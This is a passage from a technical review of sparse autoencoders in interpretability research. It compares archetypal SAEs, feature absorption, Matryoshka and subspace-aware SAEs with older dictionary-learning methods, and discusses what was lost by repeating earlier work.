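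On each of seven real datasets, semi-NMF and convex NMF both recovered the known categories better than k-means, with semi-NMF always slightly ahead. Convex NMF gave sparser codes, with 49% to 64% of the weights above zero compared with 82% to nearly 100% for semi-NMF, though SAE codes are much sparser than either.

The original convex NMF algorithm is too slow for activations because it uses a table of the inner products between all pairs of data points. For 250 million activations, this table would have about 6 × 10¹⁶ entries.

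### Keeping only the extreme points

Thurau, Kersting and Bauckhage (2009), in *Convex Non-negative Matrix Factorization in the Wild*, shrank the problem by building atoms only from corners of the convex hull. This loses nothing in principle, because every other data point is itself a mixture of the corners. But finding all the corners is hopeless in many dimensions, so they settled for some of them. Kersting, Wahabzada and colleagues, in *Convex NMF on Non-Convex Massiv Data*, describe the procedure:

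1. Compute the leading principal components of the data, and project the data onto the plane spanned by each pair of them.
2. Find the corners of the flattened cloud in each plane, which is fast in two dimensions.
3. Pool the original data points behind these corners, and choose the m of them that best rebuild the pool.
4. Compute a code for each data point separately, on as many processors as are available.

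Step 2 works because a corner is the furthest point in some direction. A direction within the plane is also a direction in the full space, so a corner of the flattened cloud is a corner of the original one. A flattened cloud has few corners, and their number grows very slowly as the data grows. Kersting and colleagues applied an extended version of the method to 4 million images and to 150 million votes on groups of players in an online game.

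The original method places no atoms inside the cloud of data points. When Kersting and colleagues generated ten clusters of points in a plane, it placed atoms only at the outer clusters. To address this, their extension splits the data into smaller and smaller groups and looks for corners within each group.

In high dimensions, all the data points may lie on the boundary of their convex hull. This was true of a dataset of 35,832 human poses, each described by 48 numbers, that later researchers used to test a related method. Activations have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, so keeping all the extreme points would probably keep nearly all the data. Any practical method therefore has to choose among them.

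### What a coreset guarantees

A coreset is a small weighted set of points that can stand in for the full data. Bachem, Lucic and Krause (2017), in *Practical Coreset Constructions for Machine Learning*, describe solutions found on it as "provably competitive" with those found on all the data. Write φ(Q) for the total squared error of a set of archetypes Q on the full data, and φ_C(Q) for the weighted error on the smaller set C. In the strict sense, C is a coreset if

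|φ(Q) − φ_C(Q)| ≤ ε φ(Q)

for every possible Q with at most m archetypes. With ε = 0.1, the error on C is never more than 10% off.

Mair and Brefeld (2019), in *Coresets for Archetypal Analysis*, construct a coreset in two passes over the data. The first pass computes the mean, and the second computes each point's squared distance from it. They then sample points with probability proportional to this squared distance, so points far from the mean are more likely to be included. Each sampled point gets a weight inversely proportional to its probability, so that the weighted error matches the error on the full dataset on average.

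Their guarantee is weaker than the strict definition. It allows an error of εV, where V is the total squared distance of the data from the mean, and it holds only if the hull of the archetypes contains the mean. The error of the sample's best archetypes on the full data is therefore at most 2εV above the minimum. If the best possible archetypes leave 10% of the variance unexplained and ε is 0.05, the sample's best archetypes could leave up to 20%.

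Mair and Brefeld also state that every coreset for k-means is a coreset for archetypal analysis, because a point is never further from the hull of Q than from the nearest member of Q. A NeurIPS reviewer doubted that this holds for the strict definition of a coreset, and a counterexample shows that it does not. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 points spread evenly from 0 to 1, and one more at 1.01. Dropping the extra point and counting the one at 1 twice changes the k-means error for any two centres by at most about 0.1%. But for the archetypes 0 and 1, the point at 1.01 is the only source of error, so the error on the reduced set is zero, which is 100% off.

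Another reviewer pointed out that the theorems bound the error but not the archetypes, so a sample could give a similar error with different archetypes. This matters in interpretability, where researchers want to understand what the atoms represent.

In experiments with 25 archetypes, the samples saved a lot of time, but their accuracy varied between datasets. On 515,345 songs, a sample of 5,000 points was 39 times faster than the full data and gave an error 12.4% higher. A uniform random sample of the same size gave an error 31.7% higher. On 581,012 records of forest cover, the error was 79.1% higher even with 5,000 points.

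The theorem probably doesn't cover these samples. The sample size it requires grows with dm log m/ε², where d is the number of dimensions and m is the number of atoms, and includes an unknown constant. If the constant is 1 and ε is 0.1, the song data would require a sample of about 720,000 points, more than the number of songs. For 3,840 atoms in 768 dimensions, a typical size for an SAE on an image model, the same formula gives 2.4 billion points.

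### The archetypal SAE

Fel and colleagues write the dictionary of their archetypal SAE as

D = WC.

The rows of D are the atoms, and the rows of C are candidate points. The entries of W are nonnegative and each row sums to one, so every atom is a weighted average of candidates. Training updates W and the encoder but leaves C fixed. After each step, the algorithm sets negative entries of W to zero and rescales each row to sum to one.

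Using every activation as a candidate would be impractical, because with 3,840 atoms and 250 million activations, W would have about 10¹² entries. Fel and colleagues instead ran k-means on the activations and used the 32,000 centroids as C. W then has 123 million entries, still about 42 times as many as an ordinary dictionary with 3,840 atoms.

Centroids are averages, so they lie further inside the cloud than the points they replace. Suppose k-means merges (4, 0) and (3, 1) into the centroid (3.5, 0.5), and all other points lie higher up. No atom can now point along the horizontal axis. The relaxed version of the archetypal SAE allows for this with a small correction:

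D = WC + Λ,

where each row of Λ has a length of at most δ. In the example, a correction of length 0.71 would bring the atom back to (4, 0).

Fel and colleagues borrow the idea of building atoms from data points, naming their method after archetypal analysis and crediting Cutler and Breiman in the abstract. Convex NMF is a closer match to their method, because an SAE's weights don't add up to one. They cite Ding and colleagues for convex NMF and include it in their comparisons.

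They credit earlier work less for ways of choosing C. They compared k-means with three outlier detectors and with taking the corners of the cloud after reducing it to ten principal components, and k-means worked best. Taking the corners resembles the method of Thurau and colleagues, whom they cite only in a general list of related work. They don't cite Mair and Brefeld.

C is not a coreset in the strict sense. *Probabilistic methods for approximate archetypal analysis* (2021) describes two separate ways to shrink archetypal analysis. One can build the archetypes from fewer points, as C does, or measure the error on fewer points, as a coreset does. The archetypal SAE still trains on all the activations. C's points also have no weights, and there is no proven bound on the error. Fel and colleagues chose it because it worked well in practice.

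They do prove a bound on how much two archetypal dictionaries can differ. If the datasets A and A′ behind them differ by at most ε, then

‖D − D′‖ ≤ √m ε + 2√m min(‖A‖, ‖A′‖),

where ‖A‖² is the sum of the squares of all the numbers in A. The bound should approach zero when the datasets become identical, but the second term stays the same. It equals the largest possible size of one dictionary plus the largest possible size of the other, so any two archetypal dictionaries satisfy it. The result limits the length of the atoms and says nothing useful about whether runs will agree.

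### Results on DINOv2

The main experiment used dictionaries of 2,000 atoms for DINOv2, with 90% of the weights at zero. Fel and colleagues trained each method several times and measured stability with MCC, the one-to-one matching score. The last column gives one minus the average cosine similarity between an atom and the nearest real activation, so lower values mean the atoms are closer to the data.

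| Method | Variance explained (R²) | Stability | Distance from data |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU SAE | 83.9% | 0.710 | 0.451 |
| TopK SAE | 89.5% | 0.542 | 0.551 |
| JumpReLU SAE | 89.9% | 0.539 | 0.551 |
| Semi-NMF | 67.4% | 0.925 | 0.430 |
| Convex NMF | 55.5% | 0.933 | 0.087 |
| Relaxed archetypal SAE | 89.3% | 0.927 | 0.060 |

The relaxed archetypal SAE explains as much variance as a TopK SAE and is about as stable as convex NMF, so it seems to combine the strengths of both. Fel and colleagues attribute its stability to the restriction on its atoms.

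The row for semi-NMF casts doubt on this explanation. Semi-NMF has a stability of 0.925, even though its atoms can point in any direction and are about as far from the data as those of a ReLU SAE. Its stability therefore can't come from requiring atoms to be averages of data points.

The archetypal dictionary is also less varied than that of the TopK SAE. The strongest common direction among its atoms accounts for 17% of their total squared length, compared with 0.7% for TopK. The stable rank, which is the inverse of this fraction, is 5.9 for the archetypal dictionary and 141.6 for TopK. Fel and colleagues regard the low stable rank as a sign of structure, but it could also mean that the atoms share a large common component.

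Two other tests favoured the archetypal SAE. One compared atoms with the directions that an image classifier uses to recognize its categories. With 32,000 atoms on a vision transformer, the average similarity between a category's direction and the closest atom was 0.29 for TopK and 0.50 for the relaxed archetypal SAE. On ConvNeXt, another image model, it was 0.17 for TopK and 0.56 for the relaxed archetypal SAE.

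The other test used collages of four objects, such as gems or flowers, drawn from sets of 9 to 20. The dictionary had one atom per object, and the score was how accurately the best atom detected each object. On DINOv2, the archetypal SAE scored 94.8%, TopK 81.4% and convex NMF 76.5%. The lower scores are weaker than they look because each object is missing from most collages, so an atom that is never active would be right 56% to 80% of the time, depending on the set.

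The poor result for convex NMF suggests that averaging data points isn't enough to find the objects. The archetypal SAE also differs from convex NMF in its encoder, how it controls sparsity and possibly its starting point.

### Identical starting dictionaries

The starting point affected stability. In the published code, W starts as an identity matrix, so each atom starts at the centroid with the same index. Brzozowski and Chung pointed out that all runs therefore begin with the same dictionary, because they use the same centroids. The TopK SAEs in the comparison began with different random dictionaries.

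Brzozowski and Chung separated the effect of the restriction from the effect of the initialization. They used Fel and colleagues' published example notebook, which analyses DINOv2 activations from pictures of rabbits, and repeated the experiment on the middle layer of Pythia-160m. The table gives the distance between the dictionaries from two runs, defined as one minus the average cosine similarity after matching their features one to one.

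| Method | Starting atoms | DINOv2: distance | DINOv2: R² | Pythia: distance | Pythia: R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK SAE | random | 0.433 | 0.573 | 0.200 | 0.937 |
| Archetypal SAE | centroids | 0.243 | 0.542 | 0.170 | 0.758 |
| TopK SAE | centroids | 0.068 | 0.570 | 0.112 | 0.914 |

An ordinary TopK SAE that starts from the centroids is much more stable than the archetypal SAE and reconstructs the activations better. Brzozowski and Chung got exactly the same numbers from an archetypal SAE with the restriction switched off. That match helps check their code but isn't separate evidence, because the two models do the same computation.

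The archetypal runs started at a distance of zero and ended 0.243 apart on DINOv2, so training made them diverge rather than stabilizing them. They stayed closer together than the TopK runs with random starts only because they started at the same place.

To test for stabilization, Brzozowski and Chung started two archetypal SAEs on Pythia-160m from different random values of W and Λ and tracked the average distance from each atom to the nearest atom in the other run. This distance fell from about 0.88 to 0.35 over 50 million tokens. It fell faster, to 0.17, for ordinary TopK SAEs with random starts, which don't have the archetypal restriction.

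This is good evidence that the restriction didn't produce the reported stability, but weaker evidence that it slows stabilization in general. If the random weights in W were spread over many centroids, the weighted averages of those centroids would all have been close to the middle of the cloud, which may be a poor place to start. Cutler and Breiman started each archetype at a randomly chosen data point. Starting each SAE run from a different random selection of centroids would be a similar test without this problem.

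Brzozowski and Chung also argue that δ keeps the atoms close to the centroids, and therefore keeps the atoms from different runs close to each other. This part of their explanation is wrong, because δ limits only Λ. W can still move an atom anywhere in the hull of the centroids, and the distance of 0.243 on DINOv2 shows that the atoms did move.

The study is small, as its authors acknowledge. It covers one category of images and one layer of one language model, uses a single group of settings, and tests random starts only on the language model. In that test, C had 4,096 centroids for 4,096 atoms, while Fel and colleagues usually had many more centroids than atoms. A larger C gives the atoms more freedom, which might explain why the archetypal SAE lost little accuracy in the original paper but a lot on Pythia-160m. The study did not repeat the tests with classifiers and collages, so it does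 not show whether the centroids also caused the improvements in those tests.

Starting from centroids can still be useful. It lets researchers compare dictionaries atom by atom, and TopK SAEs lost almost no accuracy from it on DINOv2.

### The effect of uncentered data

Cosine similarity measures the angle between two atoms as seen from the origin. If the data lie far from the origin, all the angles are small. For example, the points (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine similarity of 0.98. If we subtract their mean, (10, 0), they become (0, 1) and (0, −1), which point in opposite directions and have a similarity of −1.

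Real activations have such an offset. Brzozowski and Chung found that subtracting the mean reduced the average similarity between k-means centroids from 0.362 to 0.002 on Pythia-160m and from 0.298 to about zero on DINOv2. The offset therefore makes atoms built from uncentered centroids look more alike, even if they represent different things.

Fel and colleagues write that they standardized their data, which would remove the offset. Brzozowski and Chung found no such step in the public notebook or the accompanying software library. This doesn't settle how Fel and colleagues prepared the data for their published table. A shared offset would produce a low stable rank like that of the archetypal dictionary, but other shared components could too.

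Even then, the offset would explain only a small part of the high stability. If a shared component contributed 0.3 to every similarity, a score of 0.927 would still be about 0.90 without it. The shared start is the more important problem. Brzozowski and Chung centered the data for all the results above, and starting from centroids still had an advantage.

### Semi-NMF and stored activations in language models

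In 2025, Shafran and colleagues applied semi-NMF, a method from the same family, to the MLP neurons of language models, without the archetypal SAE's encoder. Each atom is a combination of neurons that tend to be active together, and the non-negative codes show which inputs activate it. On Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and GPT-2, adding these atoms to the activations steered the models' output towards a chosen concept better than SAE atoms did, and better than a supervised method that takes the difference between the average activations with and without the concept.

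*Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations* (Leask, Nanda and Al Moubayed, 2025) goes further than convex NMF by using individual activations as atoms. Its method, ITDA, processes the activations one by one and uses matching pursuit to approximate each from the atoms it already has. If the error is above a threshold, ITDA adds the activation as a new atom.

Suppose the activations are (1, 0), (2, 0.1) and (0, 3), and the error threshold is 10% of an activation's length. The first becomes an atom because the dictionary is empty. The second is within about 5% of a multiple of the first, so ITDA skips it. The third is perpendicular to the only atom, so it becomes the second atom. K-SVD's replacement rule is similar, but ITDA builds its whole dictionary this way.

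Building an ITDA dictionary takes about 1% of the time needed to train an SAE, so Leask and colleagues could apply ITDA to the 70-billion- and 405-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1. Each atom comes from a known position in a known text, so researchers can run the same text through another model and compare the two dictionaries directly. This comparison worked better than several established methods on a benchmark of model similarity.

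ITDA has no random starting dictionary, so two runs on the same activations in the same order give the same atoms. As with the archetypal SAE, this agreement follows from the method's design. A different order could give different atoms, because whether an activation enters the dictionary depends on the activations before it. In the example, starting with (2, 0.1) would make it an atom and exclude (1, 0). A meaningful test of stability would shuffle the activations or draw new ones, as ICASSO does by resampling the data.

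## Features that depend on one another: hierarchies, groups and subspaces

The losses in the previous sections penalize each active atom separately, regardless of which other atoms are active. But concepts often depend on one another. A text about a dog is always about an animal, and the days of the week form a cycle. By 2011, statisticians and signal-processing researchers had designed models and penalties for several kinds of dependence. SAE developers encountered the same problem when they found general concepts missing from their dictionaries.

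### Why an SAE folds "animal" into "dog"

Suppose a model represents "animal" by the direction (1, 0) and "dog" by (0, 1). Of 100 texts, 15 are about animals, and 5 of those are about dogs. A text about a dog contains both concepts, so its activation is (1, 1). A text about any other animal has the activation (1, 0). The table compares two dictionaries that both reconstruct every activation exactly.

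| | Separate atoms | Folded atoms |
|---|---|---|
| Atoms | (1, 0) and (0, 1) | (1, 0) and (1, 1) |
| Active atoms, 10 texts about other animals | 10 | 10 |
| Active atoms, 5 texts about dogs | 10 | 5 |
| Total | 20 | 15 |

The folded dictionary uses a quarter fewer active atoms, so a sparsity penalty favours it. Its atom (1, 1) means "dog, and therefore animal". Its atom (1, 0) looks like an animal atom but is inactive on dogs. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) named this pattern feature absorption. A one-layer encoder can easily produce it, because the row (1, −1) gives 1 for other animals and 0 for dogs.

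Feature splitting can happen when the dictionary has room for an atom for every species. The SAE can then drop the general "animal" atom altogether, so each text about an animal needs only one atom. Chanin and colleagues consider splitting less harmful than absorption, because people can still identify the narrower atoms. Absorption is more misleading because the general atom seems to work until someone checks the exceptions.

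They also proved that the ℓ1 penalty rewards every step towards absorption. If the dog atom contains a share δ of the animal direction, the animal atom's weight on dogs falls to 1 − δ and the average penalty is

p(2 − δ) + q,

where p is the share of texts about dogs and q the share about other animals. The proof lets the dog atom grow longer as it absorbs. With atoms of length one, the penalty on a dog text is (1 − δ) + √(1 + δ²), which still falls steadily, from 2 to 1.41.

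A simulation with four perpendicular features supported the proof. The SAE recovered all four when they occurred independently, but absorbed a general feature when a more specific one always implied it. Even when the specific feature occurred without the general one 5% of the time, the general atom's weight dropped from 1.00 to 0.67 whenever both were present.

This incentive comes from the loss, so classical dictionary learning shares it. Sun and colleagues found that replacing the encoder can make absorption milder. But a perfect optimizer would still produce the folded dictionary. *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* adds a separate cause: hierarchies create partial minima that exhibit absorption, and training can stall there.

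### Absorption in Gemma

Chanin and colleagues measured absorption in language models using a concept with a known answer, the first letter of a word. In one SAE on Gemma-2-2B, an atom detected words starting with S with an F1 score of 0.81. It did not activate on the word "short", but an atom for "short" did. That atom had only about a fifth of the main atom's similarity to the "starts with S" direction, but its weight was about five times as large, so it contributed about as much of that direction.

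Removing the "short" atom strongly reduced the model's ability to name the word's first letter. Removing the atom no longer had a significant effect once the researchers had taken the "starts with S" direction out of it. The atom had therefore absorbed information that the model uses. The researchers found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and found more of it in larger and sparser dictionaries. Their measure probably underestimates the problem, because it counts only cases where the main atoms are completely inactive and a single other atom dominates.

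### Tree-structured sparse coding

The older remedy changes the penalty. Jenatton, Mairal and colleagues (2010), in *Proximal Methods for Hierarchical Sparse Coding*, place the atoms in a tree. In one version, the penalty takes the largest absolute weight among each atom and its descendants, and adds up these values over the tree. For an animal atom with one child, dog, the penalty is

max(|z_animal|, |z_dog|) + |z_dog|.

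Once the dog atom is active with weight 1, the animal atom can have any weight up to 1 without increasing the penalty. With atoms of length one, the separate dictionary has a penalty of 1 + 1 = 2 on a dog text. The folded dictionary needs a dog weight of 1.41 and has a penalty of 2.83. Partial absorption has a penalty of 2√(1 + δ²), which is lowest at δ = 0, so absorption no longer reduces the penalty.

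The effect on absorption depends on how the penalty measures each group of weights. *Learning Hierarchical and Topographic Dictionaries with Structured Sparsity* (2011) also covers a version that uses each group's Euclidean length instead of its maximum. In this example, that penalty is 2.41 for separate atoms and 2.83 for full absorption, but only 2.30 if the dog atom contains 0.3 of the animal direction, so it would prevent full absorption but still encourage a little.

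Jenatton and colleagues report that their tree penalty takes about as much computation as the ordinary ℓ1 penalty, and they scaled the method to millions of variables. A harder problem is that someone has to choose the shape of the tree in advance, although learning decides which atom goes where. A tree also allows only one parent per atom, but "dog" implies "animal", "noun" and "starts with D". The 2011 paper handles groups that overlap without forming a tree, but the researcher must still specify them.

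### Matryoshka SAEs and nested dropout

Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, need only an order, not a tree. They divide the dictionary into nested parts, like Russian dolls, and train each part to reconstruct the activation without the atoms outside it:

loss = ‖x − x̂₁‖² + ‖x − x̂₂‖² + … + ‖x − x̂ₙ‖²,

where x̂ᵢ uses only the first mᵢ atoms.

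Suppose the smallest part contains only the animal atom. With separate atoms, it reconstructs a dog text as (1, 0), with an error of 1. With folded atoms, the animal atom is inactive on dog texts and the error is 2. Over the five dog texts, absorption adds 5 to the error and uses five fewer active atoms. If the loss also includes a penalty of λ for each active atom, absorption lowers the total only when λ is above 1. With a penalty that high, representing a feature of strength 1 adds more to the loss than it removes.

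On Gemma-2-2B, a Matryoshka SAE had an absorption rate of 0.05, compared with 0.49 for an otherwise similar BatchTopK SAE, which applies the limit on active atoms across a whole batch. Both had 65,536 atoms, with 40 active on average. The Matryoshka SAE needed one atom per first letter instead of three, but it explained 70% of the variance instead of 72% and took about 50% longer to train. Most of its scores held steady or improved as the dictionary grew, while those of other SAEs often got worse.

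Nested losses introduce their own bias. For the 15 animal texts, the best single atom is tilted 22.5° from (1, 0) towards "dog", which lowers the total error from 5 to 2.9. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso found the same merging in SAEs with too few atoms. If the animal atom picks up a little of "dog", "cat" and "horse", the dog atom has to subtract the unwanted parts of "cat" and "horse". That would make sibling atoms point away from each other, and a later test of Matryoshka SAEs found that they do.

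Oren Rippel, Michael Gelbart and Ryan Adams published the same training idea in 2014 under the name nested dropout. At each step, their method picks a random cutoff, drops every unit after it, and trains the autoencoder to reconstruct the input from the rest. One of the two versions that Bussmann and colleagues tried also draws its cutoffs at random, but it uses ten per batch and always includes the full dictionary.

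Rippel's group proved that a linear autoencoder trained this way recovers the principal components in order, so the solution is unique. The proof doesn't cover a sparse, nonlinear autoencoder with five fixed cutoffs. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes that Matryoshka training doesn't guarantee the same features across runs or sparsity levels.

### Matching pursuit as an encoder for hierarchies

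*From Flat to Hierarchical* changes the encoder instead of the loss. It starts from evidence that language models represent a general concept and its special cases in perpendicular directions, while concepts at the same level can overlap. The paper calls this conditional orthogonality. Matching pursuit seems well suited to it because each step leaves a residual perpendicular to the atom just chosen.

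The researchers tested this on an artificial tree of 20 concepts: 11 at the top level, three of which had three children each. ReLU and BatchTopK SAEs absorbed parents into children. The Matryoshka SAE kept the levels apart but gave siblings negative overlaps that the true concepts didn't have. The matching-pursuit SAE recovered both kinds of structure when siblings overlapped little or moderately, but it also failed when they overlapped strongly.

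Matching pursuit alone doesn't rule out absorption. Given the folded dictionary from the animal example, it would reconstruct a dog text perfectly in one step. The result therefore depends on which dictionary training finds, and a tight limit on the number of steps could bring absorption back.

On real models, the researchers measured overlap with the Babel function, which extends coherence from a single pair to the largest total overlap between one atom and any r others. Atoms in the matching-pursuit dictionaries overlapped more overall than those in ordinary SAEs, but the atoms that were active together overlapped less. The classical guarantees would therefore be weaker for the matching-pursuit dictionaries, even though the codes in use are easier to separate.

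The matching-pursuit SAE also explained more variance than the others at equal sparsity on four vision models, though better reconstruction is weak evidence for better atoms. The results on CLIP, a model that represents images and captions in one space, are more informative. Ordinary SAEs learned mostly separate atoms for images and text, while many matching-pursuit atoms responded to both. The paper presents the method as suited to hierarchical concepts, not as a better SAE in general.

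### Groups of atoms and circular features

Some concepts need more than one direction to represent them. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024), Engels, Michaud and colleagues found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week in one circle and the months of the year in another. Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use these circles for calculations such as counting forward from a given day.

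Statisticians had a penalty for such cases by 2006, when Ming Yuan and Yi Lin published the group lasso. It adds up the Euclidean length of each group of weights, so the weights in a group tend to be active or inactive together. With two perpendicular atoms, the code for the point (3, 3) has an ℓ1 norm of 6, and adding a diagonal atom lowers it to 4.24. If the two original atoms form one group, the group lasso penalty is already 4.24, so adding the diagonal atom doesn't reduce it.

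Aapo Hyvärinen and Patrik Hoyer learned such groups from data in 2000 with independent subspace analysis, a variant of ICA. The method allows components within a group to depend on each other but makes the groups as independent as possible. When they applied it to photographs, each group contained similar edges at slightly different positions. If an edge moved a little, the individual weights changed but their combined length stayed nearly the same. A circle of weekdays would behave similarly, with the length indicating that a day is present and the proportions indicating which day.

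*Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (Dalili and Mahdavi, 2026) builds an SAE on the same principle. The SAE divides the atoms into groups, keeps the groups whose weights have the greatest combined length, and sets the rest to zero. A penalty shrinks the dimensions that a group doesn't need.

They also proved that ordinary SAEs must split multi-dimensional features if too few atoms can be active. To reconstruct a feature of dimension n and strength t to within an error ε using k < n active atoms, a dictionary needs at least

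C(t/ε)^((n − k)/k)

atoms, where C doesn't depend on ε. For a circle and one active atom, the exponent is 1. Reaching an error of 10% takes 16 directions even if weights can be negative, and an error of 5% takes 32. Two atoms would be enough if both could be active.

In a simulation with TopK SAEs, halving the number of active atoms from 64 to 32 raised the number of atoms sharing a 16-dimensional feature from about 32 to 647. The number sharing a 4-dimensional feature stayed at about 8.

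They then compared their SAE, which used groups of six, with TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs on GPT-2. Each SAE had 24,576 atoms, with about 120 active. The last column shows the best score among the other three SAEs.

| Measure | Subspace-aware SAE | Best other SAE |
|---|---|---|
| First-letter absorption | 8.7% | 21.4% |
| Absorption in concept families, such as weekdays | 23.9% | 46.4% |
| Accuracy at identifying the family member | 86.2% | 68.9% |
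| Description score | 83.2% | 88.4% |
| Prediction quality kept after reconstruction | 98.7% | 99.7% |

The first-letter test is the fairest comparison because it scores individual atoms for every method. The family test gives the subspace-aware SAE an advantage by scoring its whole groups against the other methods' single atoms. With groups of two instead of six, its family absorption rose to 43.4%, nearly as high as that of the best other method, while a related first-letter score rose only from 11.3% to 13.9%. Its description score is lower because one sentence has to cover everything a group represents.

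The 21.4% is for the BatchTopK SAE, so Matryoshka training didn't help with first-letter absorption here, although it had reduced absorption tenfold on Gemma-2-2B. The number of active atoms may explain the difference, because absorption is worse in sparser SAEs and the Gemma comparison had only 40 active atoms.

Interventions gave evidence that the groups affect the model's predictions. In Mistral 7B, removing the part of an activation that lay in the month group's subspace cut the probability of a month name from 86.1% to 40.9%, while removing random directions had no effect.

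A circle on a plot doesn't prove that the whole subspace has meaning. *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) found little evidence that points between the days of the week represent intermediate states. If a model uses only seven separate directions, an SAE with one atom per day describes it correctly, and grouping the atoms would only be a convenience.

### Citations and grades

| Interpretability work | Older counterpart | What it cites | Grade |
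|---|---|---|---|
| Absorption study | Tree-structured sparse coding | Jenatton and colleagues, as future work | Partial borrowing |
| Matryoshka SAE | Nested dropout | A 2022 method for embeddings, not nested dropout | Credited borrowing from the newer source |
| Matching-pursuit SAE | Matching pursuit | The original algorithm and its orthogonal variant | Credited borrowing |
| Subspace-aware SAE | Group lasso, independent subspace analysis | The group lasso and later work on group sparsity, not subspace analysis | Credited borrowing |

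In the absorption study, Chanin and colleagues named hierarchical sparse coding and the group lasso as promising solutions but tried neither. Bussmann and colleagues cite that study for the problem, but they don't cite the tree-structured work that Chanin and colleagues recommend. They took their nested loss from Matryoshka representation learning, which Aditya Kusupati and colleagues developed to make embeddings usable at several lengths. An idea from 2014 thus reached interpretability through a later paper, without its original name or its uniqueness result.

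Dalili and Mahdavi used more of the older theory, including a recovery condition for groups from a 2010 paper by Yonina Eldar and colleagues. The condition has the same form as the coherence condition for single atoms, but limits the number of active groups. They acknowledge that it applies to a classical pursuit algorithm and that they haven't extended it to their one-pass encoder.

The circles themselves are a new finding about language models.

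### Every encoder assumes a geometry

Each of these methods works when concepts have the structure it was built for. Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) argue in *Projecting Assumptions* that this holds for every SAE, including those that seem to have no built-in assumptions. They show that the common nonlinearities are projections onto a set or are built from such projections. ReLU moves a vector to the nearest vector with no negative entries. TopK moves it to the nearest vector with no negative entries and at most k non-zero entries. The set determines the regions of activation space where an atom can be active.

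| Encoder | Region where an atom is active | Assumption about concepts |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU, JumpReLU | everything on one side of a flat boundary | a flat boundary separates each concept from the rest |
| TopK | a union of pyramids with their tips at the origin | concepts differ in angle and all have the same dimension |

Their simplest test uses six clusters of points in a plane, spaced 60° apart around the origin at alternating distances of 1 and 3. Each inner cluster lies inside the triangle formed by the three outer ones, so no straight line can separate it from all three. ReLU and JumpReLU atoms detected an outer cluster perfectly, but their F1 score for an inner one never exceeded about 0.5.

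Another test used five clusters with 6 to 126 dimensions. A TopK SAE explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when k was larger than the cluster's dimension. ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs adapted better because they can use more atoms for some inputs than for others.

Hindupur and colleagues designed SpaDE to show that a different assumption reveals different concepts. This SAE compares an activation with learned points instead of directions. Its weights are non-negative and add up to one, as in archetypal analysis. SpaDE detected both kinds of cluster perfectly. On image activations from DINOv2, it had the atoms that best matched single categories. It makes its own assumption, that distance separates concepts, and it sometimes divides one concept into several. The researchers present it as an example of their argument and don't claim it is the best SAE.

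The general point comes from older theory. Hyvärinen and Petteri Pajunen proved in 1999 that nonlinear ICA has no unique solution without further assumptions. Hindupur and colleagues credit a 2019 paper by Francesco Locatello and colleagues, which showed that an autoencoder can't be guaranteed to find the true factors behind its data unless its design matches how those factors produce the data. The limit on ReLU atoms is older still, since researchers in the 1960s knew that a single artificial neuron can separate classes only by a flat boundary. Hindupur and colleagues borrowed the general principle, with credit. Their new contribution was to work out what each common SAE assumes and show which concepts it misses as a result.

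The loss contains assumptions too. Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues (2026), in *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts*, point out that shuffling the patches of an image, along with their codes, leaves an SAE's loss unchanged. The loss therefore doesn't favour an atom that covers a whole object over one that covers scattered pieces of it. They add a term that encourages neighbouring patches to share part of their codes and leaves another part free for edges and small objects. They credit the idea to Markov random fields, a standard model of neighbouring pixels in computer vision, and to earlier sparse coding on graphs. On artificial data, the term improved the recovery of known concepts in 288 of 300 settings. On DINOv2, the atoms matched concepts better and covered more coherent regions, but the reconstructions lost some fine detail.

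## What the repetition cost

Because interpretability researchers were slow to use older work, they wasted some computing and research time, reached some wrong conclusions, and sometimes overlooked simpler methods that worked better. In several cases, though, the older work would not have helped much.

### How long the older remedies waited

The table below gives dates for five problems. The "older result" is an early publication that describes the problem and offers a remedy. The next column gives the first prominent interpretability work to treat the problem as a fault of SAEs. For encoders, this is a progress update from spring 2024, in which Google DeepMind's interpretability team called the SAE's encoder "a weak function with a range of issues". The last column counts years from 2022, when the Conjecture report came out, because counting from the older results would mostly measure the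 years before anyone trained SAEs on language models.

| Problem | Older result | Named in interpretability | Older remedy tried | Years after 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shrinkage | 2001 (Fan and Li's penalty) | February 2024 | February 2024 (retraining without the penalty) | 2 |
| Weak encoders | 2010 (LISTA) | Spring 2024 | Spring 2024 (gradient pursuit) | 2 |
| Unused or poorly learned atoms | 2006 (K-SVD) | 2023 | 2023 (replacing atoms), 2026 (the full algorithm) | 1 and 4 |
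| Disagreement between runs | 2003 (ICASSO) | 2025 | 2025 (using agreement to choose k) | 3 |
| Atoms unlike the data | 1994 (archetypal analysis) | 2025 | 2025 (archetypal SAE) | 3 |

Researchers tried every remedy except the full K-SVD algorithm in the same year that they named the problem it addressed. Most of the delay therefore came before anyone described the problems. This pattern is partly an artefact, because people often wait to publish a problem until they have a solution.

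The dates do not show what researchers knew or tried in private. Bricken and colleagues experimented with traditional dictionary learning in 2023 but published no measurements. Preprints can also appear a year before the final version of a paper. A delay in adopting a remedy does harm only if the remedy works. The selection of problems is also biased because it omits older ideas that SAE developers used from the start, such as fixing the length of the atoms.

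### Computing and research time

The best published figures on computing come from Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope collection. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan et al., 2024) describes more than 400 SAEs, or over 2,000 counting versions with different sparsity levels, each trained on 4 to 16 billion tokens. The project used over 20% of the compute used to train GPT-3 and stored about 20 pebibytes of activations. Google DeepMind (2024) put the project's compute at about 15% of that used to train Gemma 2 9B.

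Training GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ arithmetic operations. Gemma Scope took at least a fifth as many, or 6 × 10²². This would take about 175,000 chip-hours on chips that sustain 10¹⁴ operations per second and cost a few hundred thousand dollars at one or two dollars per chip-hour.

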